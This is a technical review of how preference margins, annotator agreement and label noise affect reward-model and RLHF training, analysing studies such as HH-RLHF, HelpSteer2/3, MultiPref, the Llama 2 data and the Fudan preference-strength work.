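1. The starting model serves as the opponent.
2. The current model writes one response to each prompt and the opponent writes the other. Annotators choose, and training pushes the current model towards responses likely to beat the opponent.
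3. After a fixed number of rounds, the trained model becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats about R_max times.

A lemma in the paper explains why this works. If a response beats the opponent's by no more than 1 in reward, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win rate against that opponent. The exponential factor therefore disappears as long as comparisons stay within that limit. The main theorem gives a bound on the number of comparisons that grows as R_max⁷, assuming that choice probabilities are linear in a known set of features.

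Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) when R_max is between about 2 and 21. At a reward difference of 21, the worse response would win about once in a billion comparisons. The theorem resolves an open question about growth rates, but the account of lopsided comparisons matters more in practice.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model as the annotator. After the second round, the model beat its starting version about 87% of the time, whichever opponent it had trained against. Its average reward was −3.35 when both responses came from the current model and −4.09 when one came from the starting model. After the third round, the win rates were 91% and 89%. (The table gives third-round rewards of −2.63 and −0.02, in the opposite order to the paper's description and its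 main results, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

This fits the theory, but closeness may not be the whole explanation. When both responses come from the current model, the training data also match what that model writes, which could help even if the margins were the same.

### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Optimal experimental design, a long-established branch of statistics, deals with choosing which measurements to make before making them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the choice of which pairs to send to annotators. For a linear reward model, the Fisher information in a set of pairs is

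I = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is the Hessian from the *MARS* derivation, with the same feature differences ψ, added up over the pairs. For a neural network, they take the features from the layer just before the final score. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, selects the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of I, which makes the range of plausible weights as small as possible in volume. A batch that neglects any one direction gets a low determinant, however informative it is in the others.

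The theory assumes that each selected pair receives a new label, and it doesn't put the closest pairs first. Shen and colleagues recommend varied comparisons with moderate reward differences. They liken an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

The formula shows why the ideal difference is moderate rather than zero. Responses that differ more in their features also tend to differ more in reward. If the two grow in proportion, the information in a pair is proportional to c(Δ)Δ², which peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where 92% of people agree. For directions at right angles to the weight vector, only c(Δ) matters, so the best margin is zero. The best margin for a rule that has to cover every direction lies between these two values.

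The same peak appears when a developer measures a large gap. Suppose the true gap is 6 and the developer wants to estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. Comparing the two responses directly takes about 1,620 votes. If two other responses divide the gap into three steps of 2, comparing neighbours takes about 340 votes in total. Steps much smaller than 2 would take more votes, because the errors of many steps add up.

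Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF, using representations from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In each round, they drew 500 prompts at random and used each method to select between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. A separate "golden" reward model labelled the selected pairs, and the researchers retrained a small reward model on all the pairs labelled so far. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

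Two versions of D-optimality gave the best and most stable results. One of them also accounted for the pairs already labelled. The tests used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, and measured how well the reward model ordered the responses and how good its top choice was. Shen and colleagues show the gains only in graphs, so their size is hard to state.

Entropy sampling picks the pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 50%, which are also those with the smallest absolute model margins. The first version of *MARS* chooses its seeds the same way. Entropy sampling did worse than D-optimality even though every selected pair got a fresh label, which the paraphrased pairs in *MARS* don't get. It improved more than any other method when the candidates included responses to different prompts, perhaps because those pairs are more varied. Because the annotator was a reward model, the experiment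 doesn't show how well any of these rules would work with careless or inconsistent human annotators.

### Ranking a pair and measuring a gap

A simple calculation reconciles these results. Suppose independent annotators compare the same two responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The developer might want to know which response is better, or how much better it is.

| Latent margin | Votes for a 95% chance that the majority picks the better response | Votes to estimate the margin with a standard error of 0.5 |
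|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,080 | 16 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | about 90 |
| 6 | 1 | about 1,620 |

Noise conditions concern the middle column. They rule out or limit the pairs that need enormous numbers of votes to rank, so they favour clear preferences. Fisher information and exponential dependence on the reward range concern the last column, where it is the lopsided pairs that need many votes.

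The theories also hold different things fixed. A noise condition compares one population of prompts with another in which people agree more. Experimental design takes people's preferences as given and selects the next pair to label. So learning can be easier when people agree, and the next label can still be most useful on a pair where they disagree.

Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous training pairs. Their theorem doesn't imply this, because removing close pairs from the training data leaves people just as divided about the prompts the model will face in use. Filtering could still help if the labels on close pairs are unusually noisy or the model overfits them, but that would need to be tested.

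### What policy training needs

How much the size of a gap matters depends on how a developer uses the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, so only the order counts. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also depends on size. Chen and colleagues give the standard solution, in which the trained policy (the language model's probabilities for its responses) satisfies

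π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and we consider only those two, the trained policy writes the better one with probability σ(Δ/β).

With β = 1, a gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A reward model that gives one gap instead of the other still ranks the pair correctly but produces a noticeably different policy. Doubling every reward and also doubling β changes nothing, so tuning β can correct the overall scale of the rewards but not the relative sizes of the gaps. The relative sizes also matter across prompts, because a change to the policy's weights may improve one answer and worsen another, and the gaps determine whether the gain outweighs the loss.

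Policy training therefore needs the right order first, then reasonable estimates of small and moderate gaps. It rarely needs precise estimates of very large ones. With β = 1, mistaking a gap of 6 for one of 10 raises the better response's probability only from 99.8% to 99.995%. The same mistake matters more under a stronger penalty, raising the probability from 77% to 88% at β = 5.

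## What annotators' agreement and grades show about human pairs

*MARS* assumes that every human-labelled pair has a margin above some fixed value, γ_org, on the grounds that human preferences are clear. Annotators' votes and grades provide a way to test whether preferences are that clear without using a reward model. They can't prove that a margin is exactly zero, because a margin of 0.01 would produce almost the same votes. But they can put an upper limit on γ_org and give a rough idea of how many pairs have margins near zero.

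### What an average agreement rate can settle

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported 72.6 ± 1.5% agreement among the labellers who produced their training data in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Both rates are above the 50% expected from random choices.

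These figures are averages, so they can't show whether any pairs are close, even though they sound low. Suppose that two annotators judge a pair independently, and each picks the better response with probability p. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% then fits a dataset with no close pairs, in which p is 0.755 for every pair (a latent margin of about 1.1). It fits equally well if 74% of the pairs are coin flips and everybody agrees on the other 26%, since 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.63.

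Four votes on each pair would start to tell these datasets apart.

| How four votes split | Every pair has a margin of 1.1 | 74% coin flips, 26% unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 33% | 35% |
| 3–1 | 47% | 37% |
| 2–2 | 21% | 28% |

The differences are small, so researchers would need many pairs to see them.

An average agreement of 63% puts a ceiling of 1.1 on γ_org, because agreement would be higher if every latent margin were above 1.1. OpenAI's figure gives a ceiling of about 1.6. Both ceilings are below the roughly 2.4 that γ_org would have to reach before synthetic pairs with small margins could raise curvature in every direction.

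Agreement also determines the average curvature factor, which matters more to the argument for synthetic pairs than the smallest margin does. At the latent margin, the curvature factor is p(1 − p), and the expression for agreement can be rearranged to give

average of p(1 − p) = (1 − agreement rate) / 2

The average curvature factor for human pairs is 0.185 using Anthropic's figure and 0.137 using OpenAI's, regardless of how the individual margins are spread. The factor reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the margin is zero, so even if every synthetic pair had zero margin, their average would be only 1.35 or 1.8 times the human average. These ratios apply to a reward model whose margins match the latent ones.

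The calculation assumes that all annotators are equally accurate. If Anthropic's researchers picked the better response 90% of the time, the crowd workers would need to pick it only 66% of the time for the two groups to reach 63% agreement, which would mean a margin of about 0.7 for the crowd workers.

Agreement can also be low on more specialised tasks. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, more than one person compared the results for 154 pairs, and they agreed on 59.1% of them. The margin of error is about 8 points because the sample is small, and some annotations express no decisive preference, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier two.

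### Several votes on the same pair

*Diverging Preferences* provides the most detailed public evidence. It uses the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had previously published only combined labels. For HelpSteer2, it also includes the pairs that the makers had dropped because annotators disagreed too much, which brought the total to about 12,000. The four votes on each MultiPref pair came from a pool of 189 annotators.

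*Diverging Preferences* calls a pair diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better, unless every vote on it is a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

Neither percentage measures the share of close pairs. The definition leaves out pairs on which annotators disagreed but all had weak preferences, which are the most likely to be close. It also includes pairs with a single dissenter. If every pair had a latent margin of 2 and annotators had to choose, at least one of four would still dissent on 40% of pairs. With three annotators, the figure would be 31%. This may explain part of the gap between the datasets, since many HelpSteer2 pairs have only three votes.

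Cohen's kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The quadratic weighted version also accounts for how far apart two grades are, so a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" counts far more than one between opposite slight preferences. *Diverging Preferences* reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

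When annotators simply choose one of two responses shown in random order, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. This allows only a rough comparison with the older figures, because the newer values come from graded scales that include ties.

| Data | Kappa | Latent margin if all pairs were equally clear | Average curvature factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, researchers and crowd workers | 0.26 | 1.1 | 0.185 |
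| MultiPref | 0.268 | 1.1 | 0.183 |
| HelpSteer2, differences between ratings | 0.389 | 1.5 | 0.153 |
| OpenAI, training labellers | 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.137 |

If every MultiPref pair had a margin of 2, kappa would be about 0.58. The actual kappa is less than half that, so MultiPref's annotators disagree much more than they would if one of them occasionally dissented on otherwise clear pairs.

### Why annotators disagree

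To find the causes of the disagreements, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
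| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety of the answer | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements concern taste. In one MultiPref example, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The responses are 356 and 53 words long, and which is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. Underspecified prompts cause a different problem, because annotators are in effect judging answers to different questions. When a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server and the other displayed a command prompt.

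Mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or take less seriously than others do, play a part in only 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. If an annotator overlooks a serious mistake, the pair may be clear to a careful reader and the label is noise. A preference for the shorter answer about necklaces isn't noise in this sense.

The percentages come from 50 pairs per dataset, so a figure of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

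A pair can be close for a group of annotators even if no individual finds it difficult. If half the annotators have a margin of +3 and the other half −3, each annotator would make the same choice about 95% of the time, but the group would split evenly. A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward for everyone would give this pair a latent margin of zero. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. So human preferences may well be clear, as *MARS* supposes, even if the pooled labels are not.

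Some annotators do seem undecided, however. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses they were comparing, found more disagreement among annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. Switching between responses could help developers identify close pairs without paying for several votes, although the study found only an association.

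### How strongly people prefer the chosen response

Annotators' grades of preference strength are another source of evidence. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of language models, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two model responses and graded the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected over a million comparisons this way. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured pairwise accuracy separately for each grade.

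| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The overall accuracies are much nearer to those for the weakest grade than to those for the strongest, which limits how the grades can be distributed. If the overall figures are plain averages over all the test pairs, at least a third of the helpfulness pairs and at least about 55% of the safety pairs had one of the two weakest grades. These minimums assume that no pair was graded "significantly better", and any such pairs would raise the shares.

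The annotators themselves had said that the difference was negligible or that they were unsure in the pairs where the reward model scored 54.7%. That accuracy alone wouldn't show that people were split, because a poor reward model could score the same on perfectly clear pairs. Meta's researchers also report that annotators agreed with one another more often on distinct responses than on similar ones. They considered accuracy on the distinct pairs the most important for improving their chat model, whereas *MARS* has the opposite emphasis.

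As Meta collected comparisons from better versions of the chat model, annotators graded a larger share of pairs "negligibly better/unsure". The gap in quality between the responses in a human-labelled pair therefore depends partly on which models wrote them, and a figure from one dataset may not hold for another.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected direct comparisons for the HelpSteer2 prompts, which previously had only separate ratings of each response. Three to five annotators judged most pairs on a scale from −3 to 3. The scale had no zero, so annotators had to prefer one response unless they marked both as invalid. The researchers kept the three votes closest to one another, dropped the pair if those votes were more than two points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number.

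Of the remaining pairs, 22% averaged 0, 33% averaged "slightly better", and only about 45% averaged "better" or "much better".

An average of 0 is stronger evidence of a close pair than it might seem. If three votes lie within two points of one another and fall on both sides of zero, each of them must be −1 or 1. So on nearly all of those 22%, three annotators chose the weakest grade available and still disagreed about which response was better. (A small proportion of pairs had fewer than three usable votes.)

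Annotators also notice differences when comparing responses that they miss when rating each one separately. They consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so equal ratings are a poor test of whether a pair is close.

A pair with a weak grade can still have a large latent margin. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone would call the correct one slightly better, so the margin would be large even though the grade is the weakest possible. A close pair can also receive a strong grade from one annotator if others prefer the other answer just as strongly.

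Grades also depend on who collects them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 pairs. The averages cluster near −2 and 2 in the general, science and programming parts, but near 0 in the multilingual part, as they do in HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers suggest that Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for the first three parts, may have trained them to give firmer judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared.

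Neither explanation is enough on its own. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the averages cluster near 0. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, but their averages cluster near −2 and 2. Until someone separates these influences, a difference in average grade between two datasets can't be read as a difference in latent margins.

### Labels with no preference behind them

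These calculations assume that an annotator's choice reflects some preference, however weak. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often doesn't. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. People with no opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

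Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement errors such as misreading the task. They also point out that people can apply different meanings of "helpful" quite consistently. One annotator may reward information while another rewards emotional support, and asking each of them again would not reveal the difference.

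In the PRISM dataset, people rated chatbot answers, and some rated nearly the same prompt and answer twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such cases (20%). One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

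The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated text was identical, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. That percentage doesn't apply to labels in general, because they had selected the 44 cases for ratings that differed by at least 15 points, and they decided partly from the content whether an annotator could have had a stable view.

They also found that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators gave lower harm ratings on average. They take this to mean that inconsistency biases the ratings in one direction and so won't average out. But the scale itself could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

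Neither dataset tests choices between two responses. A person who uses the scale differently from day to day may score the same greeting 10 one day and 100 another, yet still pick the same response from a pair every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also accept that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data generally, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency improves reward models.

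If non-attitudes are common, their effect on margins depends on how they are spread across pairs. On a pair that nobody has a view about, such as two ordinary greetings, the latent margin is zero. If instead 20% of annotators answer at random on every pair, every margin shrinks, but clear pairs keep a clear majority. Even when all the other annotators agree, their preferred response gets only 90% of the votes, so the latent margin can't exceed 2.2.

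### Whether filters, ties and experts make pairs clearer

Developers could respond to this criticism by collecting cleaner labels, and Wang and colleagues report large gains in agreement from doing so. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs whose votes were still far apart, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose votes averaged 0.

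Most of that rise is weak evidence of how clear the pairs are, because selecting the votes that agree best would raise agreement even if people voted at random. With five votes for one response or the other, at least three must be the same, so the three that agree best are always unanimous. Using grades weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better measure of how clear the pairs are. It corresponds to a margin of about 1.7 if all pairs are equally clear, which is higher than any value in the earlier table, so careful instructions and training may have helped.

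Dropping whole pairs, by contrast, can produce a clearer dataset, and how much clearer depends on the number of votes per pair. Suppose a developer keeps only the pairs with unanimous votes in the dataset with 74% coin flips. With three votes per pair, a quarter of the coin flips pass by chance and make up 42% of the remaining pairs. With five votes, coin flips make up 15% of the remaining pairs. A developer with only one vote per pair can't filter this way.

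Annotators could also be allowed to call a tie, so that close pairs never receive an arbitrary label. Wang and colleagues decided against this because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Another drawback is that a tie reflects the annotator's habits as well as the pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual appeal, some experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who declared more ties also tended to agree less with the consensus.

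Expertise should help annotators notice mistakes that others miss, and it may settle disputes about facts, but it gives no reason to prefer a 53-word response about necklaces to a 356-word one. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering experience for the programming ones. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for programming, but it was also 0.896 for the general questions, which had no such requirement. All three values were calculated after votes were filtered, so they can't show whether experts agreed more before filtering. In MultiPref, two of the four people judging each pair were domain experts, and 39% of the pairs still diverged.

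### What selection hides

A dataset's makers may remove much of the evidence about close pairs before publishing it. For the original HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues and the annotation company discarded about 10% of the samples and about half of all annotations, including those of people who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 in the published data. The company also clarified its instructions over the same period, so the rise reflects both better annotation and the removal of disagreement.

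HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out about 30% of its pairs. It removed 10% because the annotators' votes were too far apart, then 22% of the rest because the votes averaged 0. The remaining pairs appear unanimous, since three votes that lie within two points of one another and don't average 0 must all favour the same response. Annotators differ only on how much better that response is.

Disagreement can also go unrecorded in pairs that stay in the dataset. Suppose five annotators vote 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3. The three closest votes are 3, 3 and 2, so one response is labelled "much better", with no sign that two of the five annotators preferred the other.

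This affects later research that relies on the published votes. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests on HelpSteer3 whether strong grades predict agreement. The researchers set aside one vote at a time, kept the cases where the other annotators agreed on the better response, and checked whether the vote they had set aside matched theirs.

| Average strength of the other votes | Votes tested | Share that agreed |
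|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The researchers conclude that strong grades predict more reproducible choices, and caution that the 100% figures apply only where the other annotators already agree. But the filter guarantees 100% in the lower two rows. If the other two votes average more than 1.5, a third vote on the opposite side would be more than two points from at least one of them, and the pair would not have been published in that form. The third annotator can disagree only when the other two both vote "slightly better" for one response and the third votes "slightly better" for the other.

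About 118 votes disagreed, each on a different pair, because a pair with a second dissenting vote would have failed the filter. Votes were therefore split on about 118 of the 2,467 pairs (4.8%) and unanimous on the rest. This rate covers only pairs that passed the filter, so disagreement may have been more common before filtering.

Selection makes the assumption in *MARS* more plausible for datasets like these than for human choices in general. But *MARS* uses HH-RLHF as its main example of human-labelled data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* criticises that dataset for limited quality control. HH-RLHF also records only one choice per pair, so there are no repeated votes to identify the close pairs.

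## What reward models measure in human-labelled data

For datasets with one vote per pair, such as HH-RLHF, researchers have used reward models to look for close pairs. They train one or more models on the dataset, score both responses in every pair, and plot the distribution of margins. These margins depend on the model as well as the pairs.

A reward model's margin on a pair is negative when the model ranks the pair against its label, so the share of negative margins in the distribution equals 100% minus pairwise accuracy.

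### Ten reward models on HH-RLHF

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed study of this kind. The team, based largely at Fudan University, is not the one that made HelpSteer2. They set aside 10% of about 170,000 HH-RLHF comparisons for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and saw the same pairs in different random orders. The team averaged the ten margins for each pair and called this average the pair's preference strength.

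In one pair, with a strength of 9.16, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one claims to give the address. In another, with a strength of 0.0027, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind. A pair about studying for a test has a strength of −5.86, which means the models scored the response the annotator rejected much higher than the chosen one. If Assumption 1 in *MARS* applied to these average margins, the running pair alone would limit γ_org to at most 0.0027.

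About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those same pairs and labels. Many others had a strength close to zero.

The ten models' margins varied most at the two extremes. For the running pair, the standard deviation of their margins was only 0.22, but that is about 80 times their average margin, so some models probably scored one response higher and some the other. Agreement among the ten is weak evidence that they are right, because they share an architecture and training data. If the data don't train a model to detect some kind of factual error, all ten will fail to detect it.

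The Fudan researchers therefore compared the human labels with GPT-4's. They sorted the validation pairs by strength into groups of 500.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | Share of human labels that matched GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 16.4% |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest strength | 95.6% |

The middle row is evidence that these pairs are close. If the margins were near zero only because the reward models had missed obvious differences, GPT-4 should have matched the human labels much more often. If it matches 95.6% of labels on clear pairs and 50% on close ones, only about 10% of the near-zero group would be clear. However, GPT-4 may miss some of the same differences as the reward models, and its single judgment doesn't show how people would split between the two responses.

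The lowest group holds only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% doesn't describe all the pairs with negative margins. It also doesn't prove that the annotators made mistakes. If 60% of people prefer one response, and GPT-4 and the reward models reliably favour it too, the other 40% will produce labels that look wrong when checked against either.

Disagreement among careful annotators could also produce the 25% figure. If every pair were equally clear, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers would mean that 24.5% of choices go against the majority. A model that ranked every pair as the majority does would then give 24.5% of the labels a negative margin.

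### Training on one level of strength at a time

The Fudan researchers next divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

| Groups, from lowest strength | The researchers' name for them | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | incorrect | below 50% |
| Third and fourth | ambiguous | about 50% |
| Fifth to tenth | normal | clearly above 50% |

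The group with the highest strength did not give the best result. Its training loss fell rapidly towards zero while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels helped considerably with this group. They give the recorded label a weight of 1 − α and the opposite label α, so widening the margin indefinitely no longer lowers the loss. With α = 0.1, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2.

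Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups clearly improved accuracy, and soft labels also reduced the harm from the lowest group. In the fourth group, soft labels made almost no difference. A training target with wider margins for stronger pairs helped slightly.

The ambiguous groups matter most for *MARS* because its first version takes its seeds from pairs like these. In this experiment, a new model trained on such pairs learned almost nothing that carried over to the validation set, though it could still have learned something too rare to show up in average accuracy.

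The results for the lowest groups are harder to interpret because they follow largely from how the researchers formed the groups. The labels in these groups contradict what the ten models learned from the full dataset. A model trained only on these pairs therefore learns roughly the reverse and scores below chance, and flipping the labels makes them agree with the ten models. This would happen whether the original labels were mistakes or minority opinions.

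A later test on the full dataset suggests that some of the supposedly wrong labels reflect consistent tastes among the annotators. Models trained on the original labels did better on the original validation labels than models trained with flipped or softened ones. Consistent tastes explain this advantage better than overfitting to noise, the explanation Wang and colleagues give, because memorising random mistakes in the training data can't help a model predict random mistakes in other pairs. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, the models trained with corrected labels were more stable and did better overall, so the ranking of the methods depends on whose labels count as correct.

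### What happens when others flip the labels

If most labels with low margins are wrong, flipping them should help in other experiments too. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested this as part of a benchmark of 13 methods for cleaning preference data. They flipped suspicious labels, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

They identified suspicious labels in two main ways. First, they followed the Fudan method, using the average margins of eight models trained on the dataset. They flipped the labels on between 10% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. Second, they used six publicly available reward models and flipped a label when more than half of them scored the rejected response higher.

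| Dataset | Source of the labels | Score with original labels | Lowest margins flipped | Flipped by majority of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | people | 6.00 | 5.25 | 7.01 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 6.51 | 5.21 | 5.46 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 6.32 | 6.13 | 3.18 |

Flipping labels clearly raised the score in only one of the eight cases, HH-RLHF with outside models. This fits the view that HH-RLHF has many reversed labels. But the reward model that scored the answers may share some of the six models' biases, which would favour this method. Flipping by the dataset's own margins, as the Fudan researchers did, lowered the score on the same data.

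Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the six models had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and flipping the label can't repair a pair whose prompt gives annotators nothing to judge. Some of the labels were correct. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) identifies six sources of unreliability in HH-RLHF, also by reading examples. One is that annotators agree about what a response contains but disagree about how serious a problem is.

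Yeh and Li can't calculate how many good pairs each method wrongly flags because, as they point out, preference datasets have no verified labels.

### How the distribution changes with the model

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) compares several reward models on HH-RLHF. The last column is derived from the paper's reported accuracies.

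| Starting model | Accuracy on the test set | Share of pairs with a negative margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 58.9% | 41% |
| Llama chat, 7 billion | 71.7% | 28% |
| Llama chat, 13 billion | 72.0% | 28% |

The more accurate models also had higher average margins and a wider spread. A weak model can therefore make a dataset look full of close pairs only because it hasn't learned to tell the responses apart.

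Qin and colleagues suspect that this happens even with better models. They had GPT-4 grade part of HH-RLHF on a four-step scale like the one used for Llama 2. The grades covered the whole range, while the models' margins clustered around zero. This gives their suspicion some support, but margins and grades are measured on different scales, so a margin of 0.5 might be right for a pair graded "slightly better".

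The Llama models reached 72% accuracy on HH-RLHF, which also limits how many of its pairs can be coin flips. If 74% were coin flips and annotators were unanimous on the rest, the dataset would fit the 63% agreement rate, but no model could correctly predict more than 63% of its unseen labels.

A more general limit comes from d, the distance between a pair's preference probability and 1/2. An agreement rate of 63% fixes the average of d² at 0.065, and an accuracy of 72% requires the average of d to be at least 0.22. Both can be true only if the share of pairs with d above zero is at least

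0.22² / 0.065 = 74%

Labellers are equally likely to prefer either response in at most about a quarter of the pairs. This limit depends heavily on the agreement rate, which is measured between researchers and crowd workers. If crowd workers agree with one another 70% of the time, the limit is about half.

Training labels also affect the margins. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of HH-RLHF before training. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin of a DeBERTa reward model, and swapping 32.6% halved that of the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was much less sensitive to swapping, and DeBERTa's stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped.

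The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a fall of this kind. Suppose 95% of people prefer one response, which gives a latent margin of 2.9. If 16.3% of labels are swapped at random, only 80% of the recorded labels favour that response, and the best-fitting margin falls to 1.4, even though the text of the pair and people's opinions of it haven't changed.

Swapping half the labels removes all the information they contain about preferences. DeBERTa's scores then became more correlated with response length, with the correlation rising from 0.16 to 0.39, instead of becoming random. A pair can therefore have a wide score margin just because one response is longer.

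The distribution of margins also depends on how long the model has trained. After about 10,000 steps, or roughly two passes through the data, the ordinary Fudan model predicted preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most pairs, in both the training and validation sets. A distribution plotted at that point would show few margins near zero, even though the same dataset had many earlier in training.

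### Margins and noise in AI-labelled data

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plots margins for UltraFeedback, most of which lie near zero. This is not evidence about human-labelled pairs, because the researchers built their training data by having a language model write five new responses to each prompt and a reward model, ArmoRM, pick the best and worst.

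The margins come from a Mistral language model trained with SimPO, not from a reward model. SimPO, a method related to DPO, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. Averaging makes these margins small compared with those from a method that adds up log-probabilities. For example, if two 200-token responses have averages of −0.9 and −1.0 and the constant is 2, their margin is only 0.2, although their total log-probabilities differ by 20.

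The reward model's margin and the language model's own margin can conflict. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives examples from similar data. In one, the reward model scored a wrong answer above a correct one, so the label preferred the wrong answer. The language model scored the correct answer −3.4 and the wrong one −8.9, which gave a margin of −5.5 for the recorded label. This margin was negative because the label was wrong.

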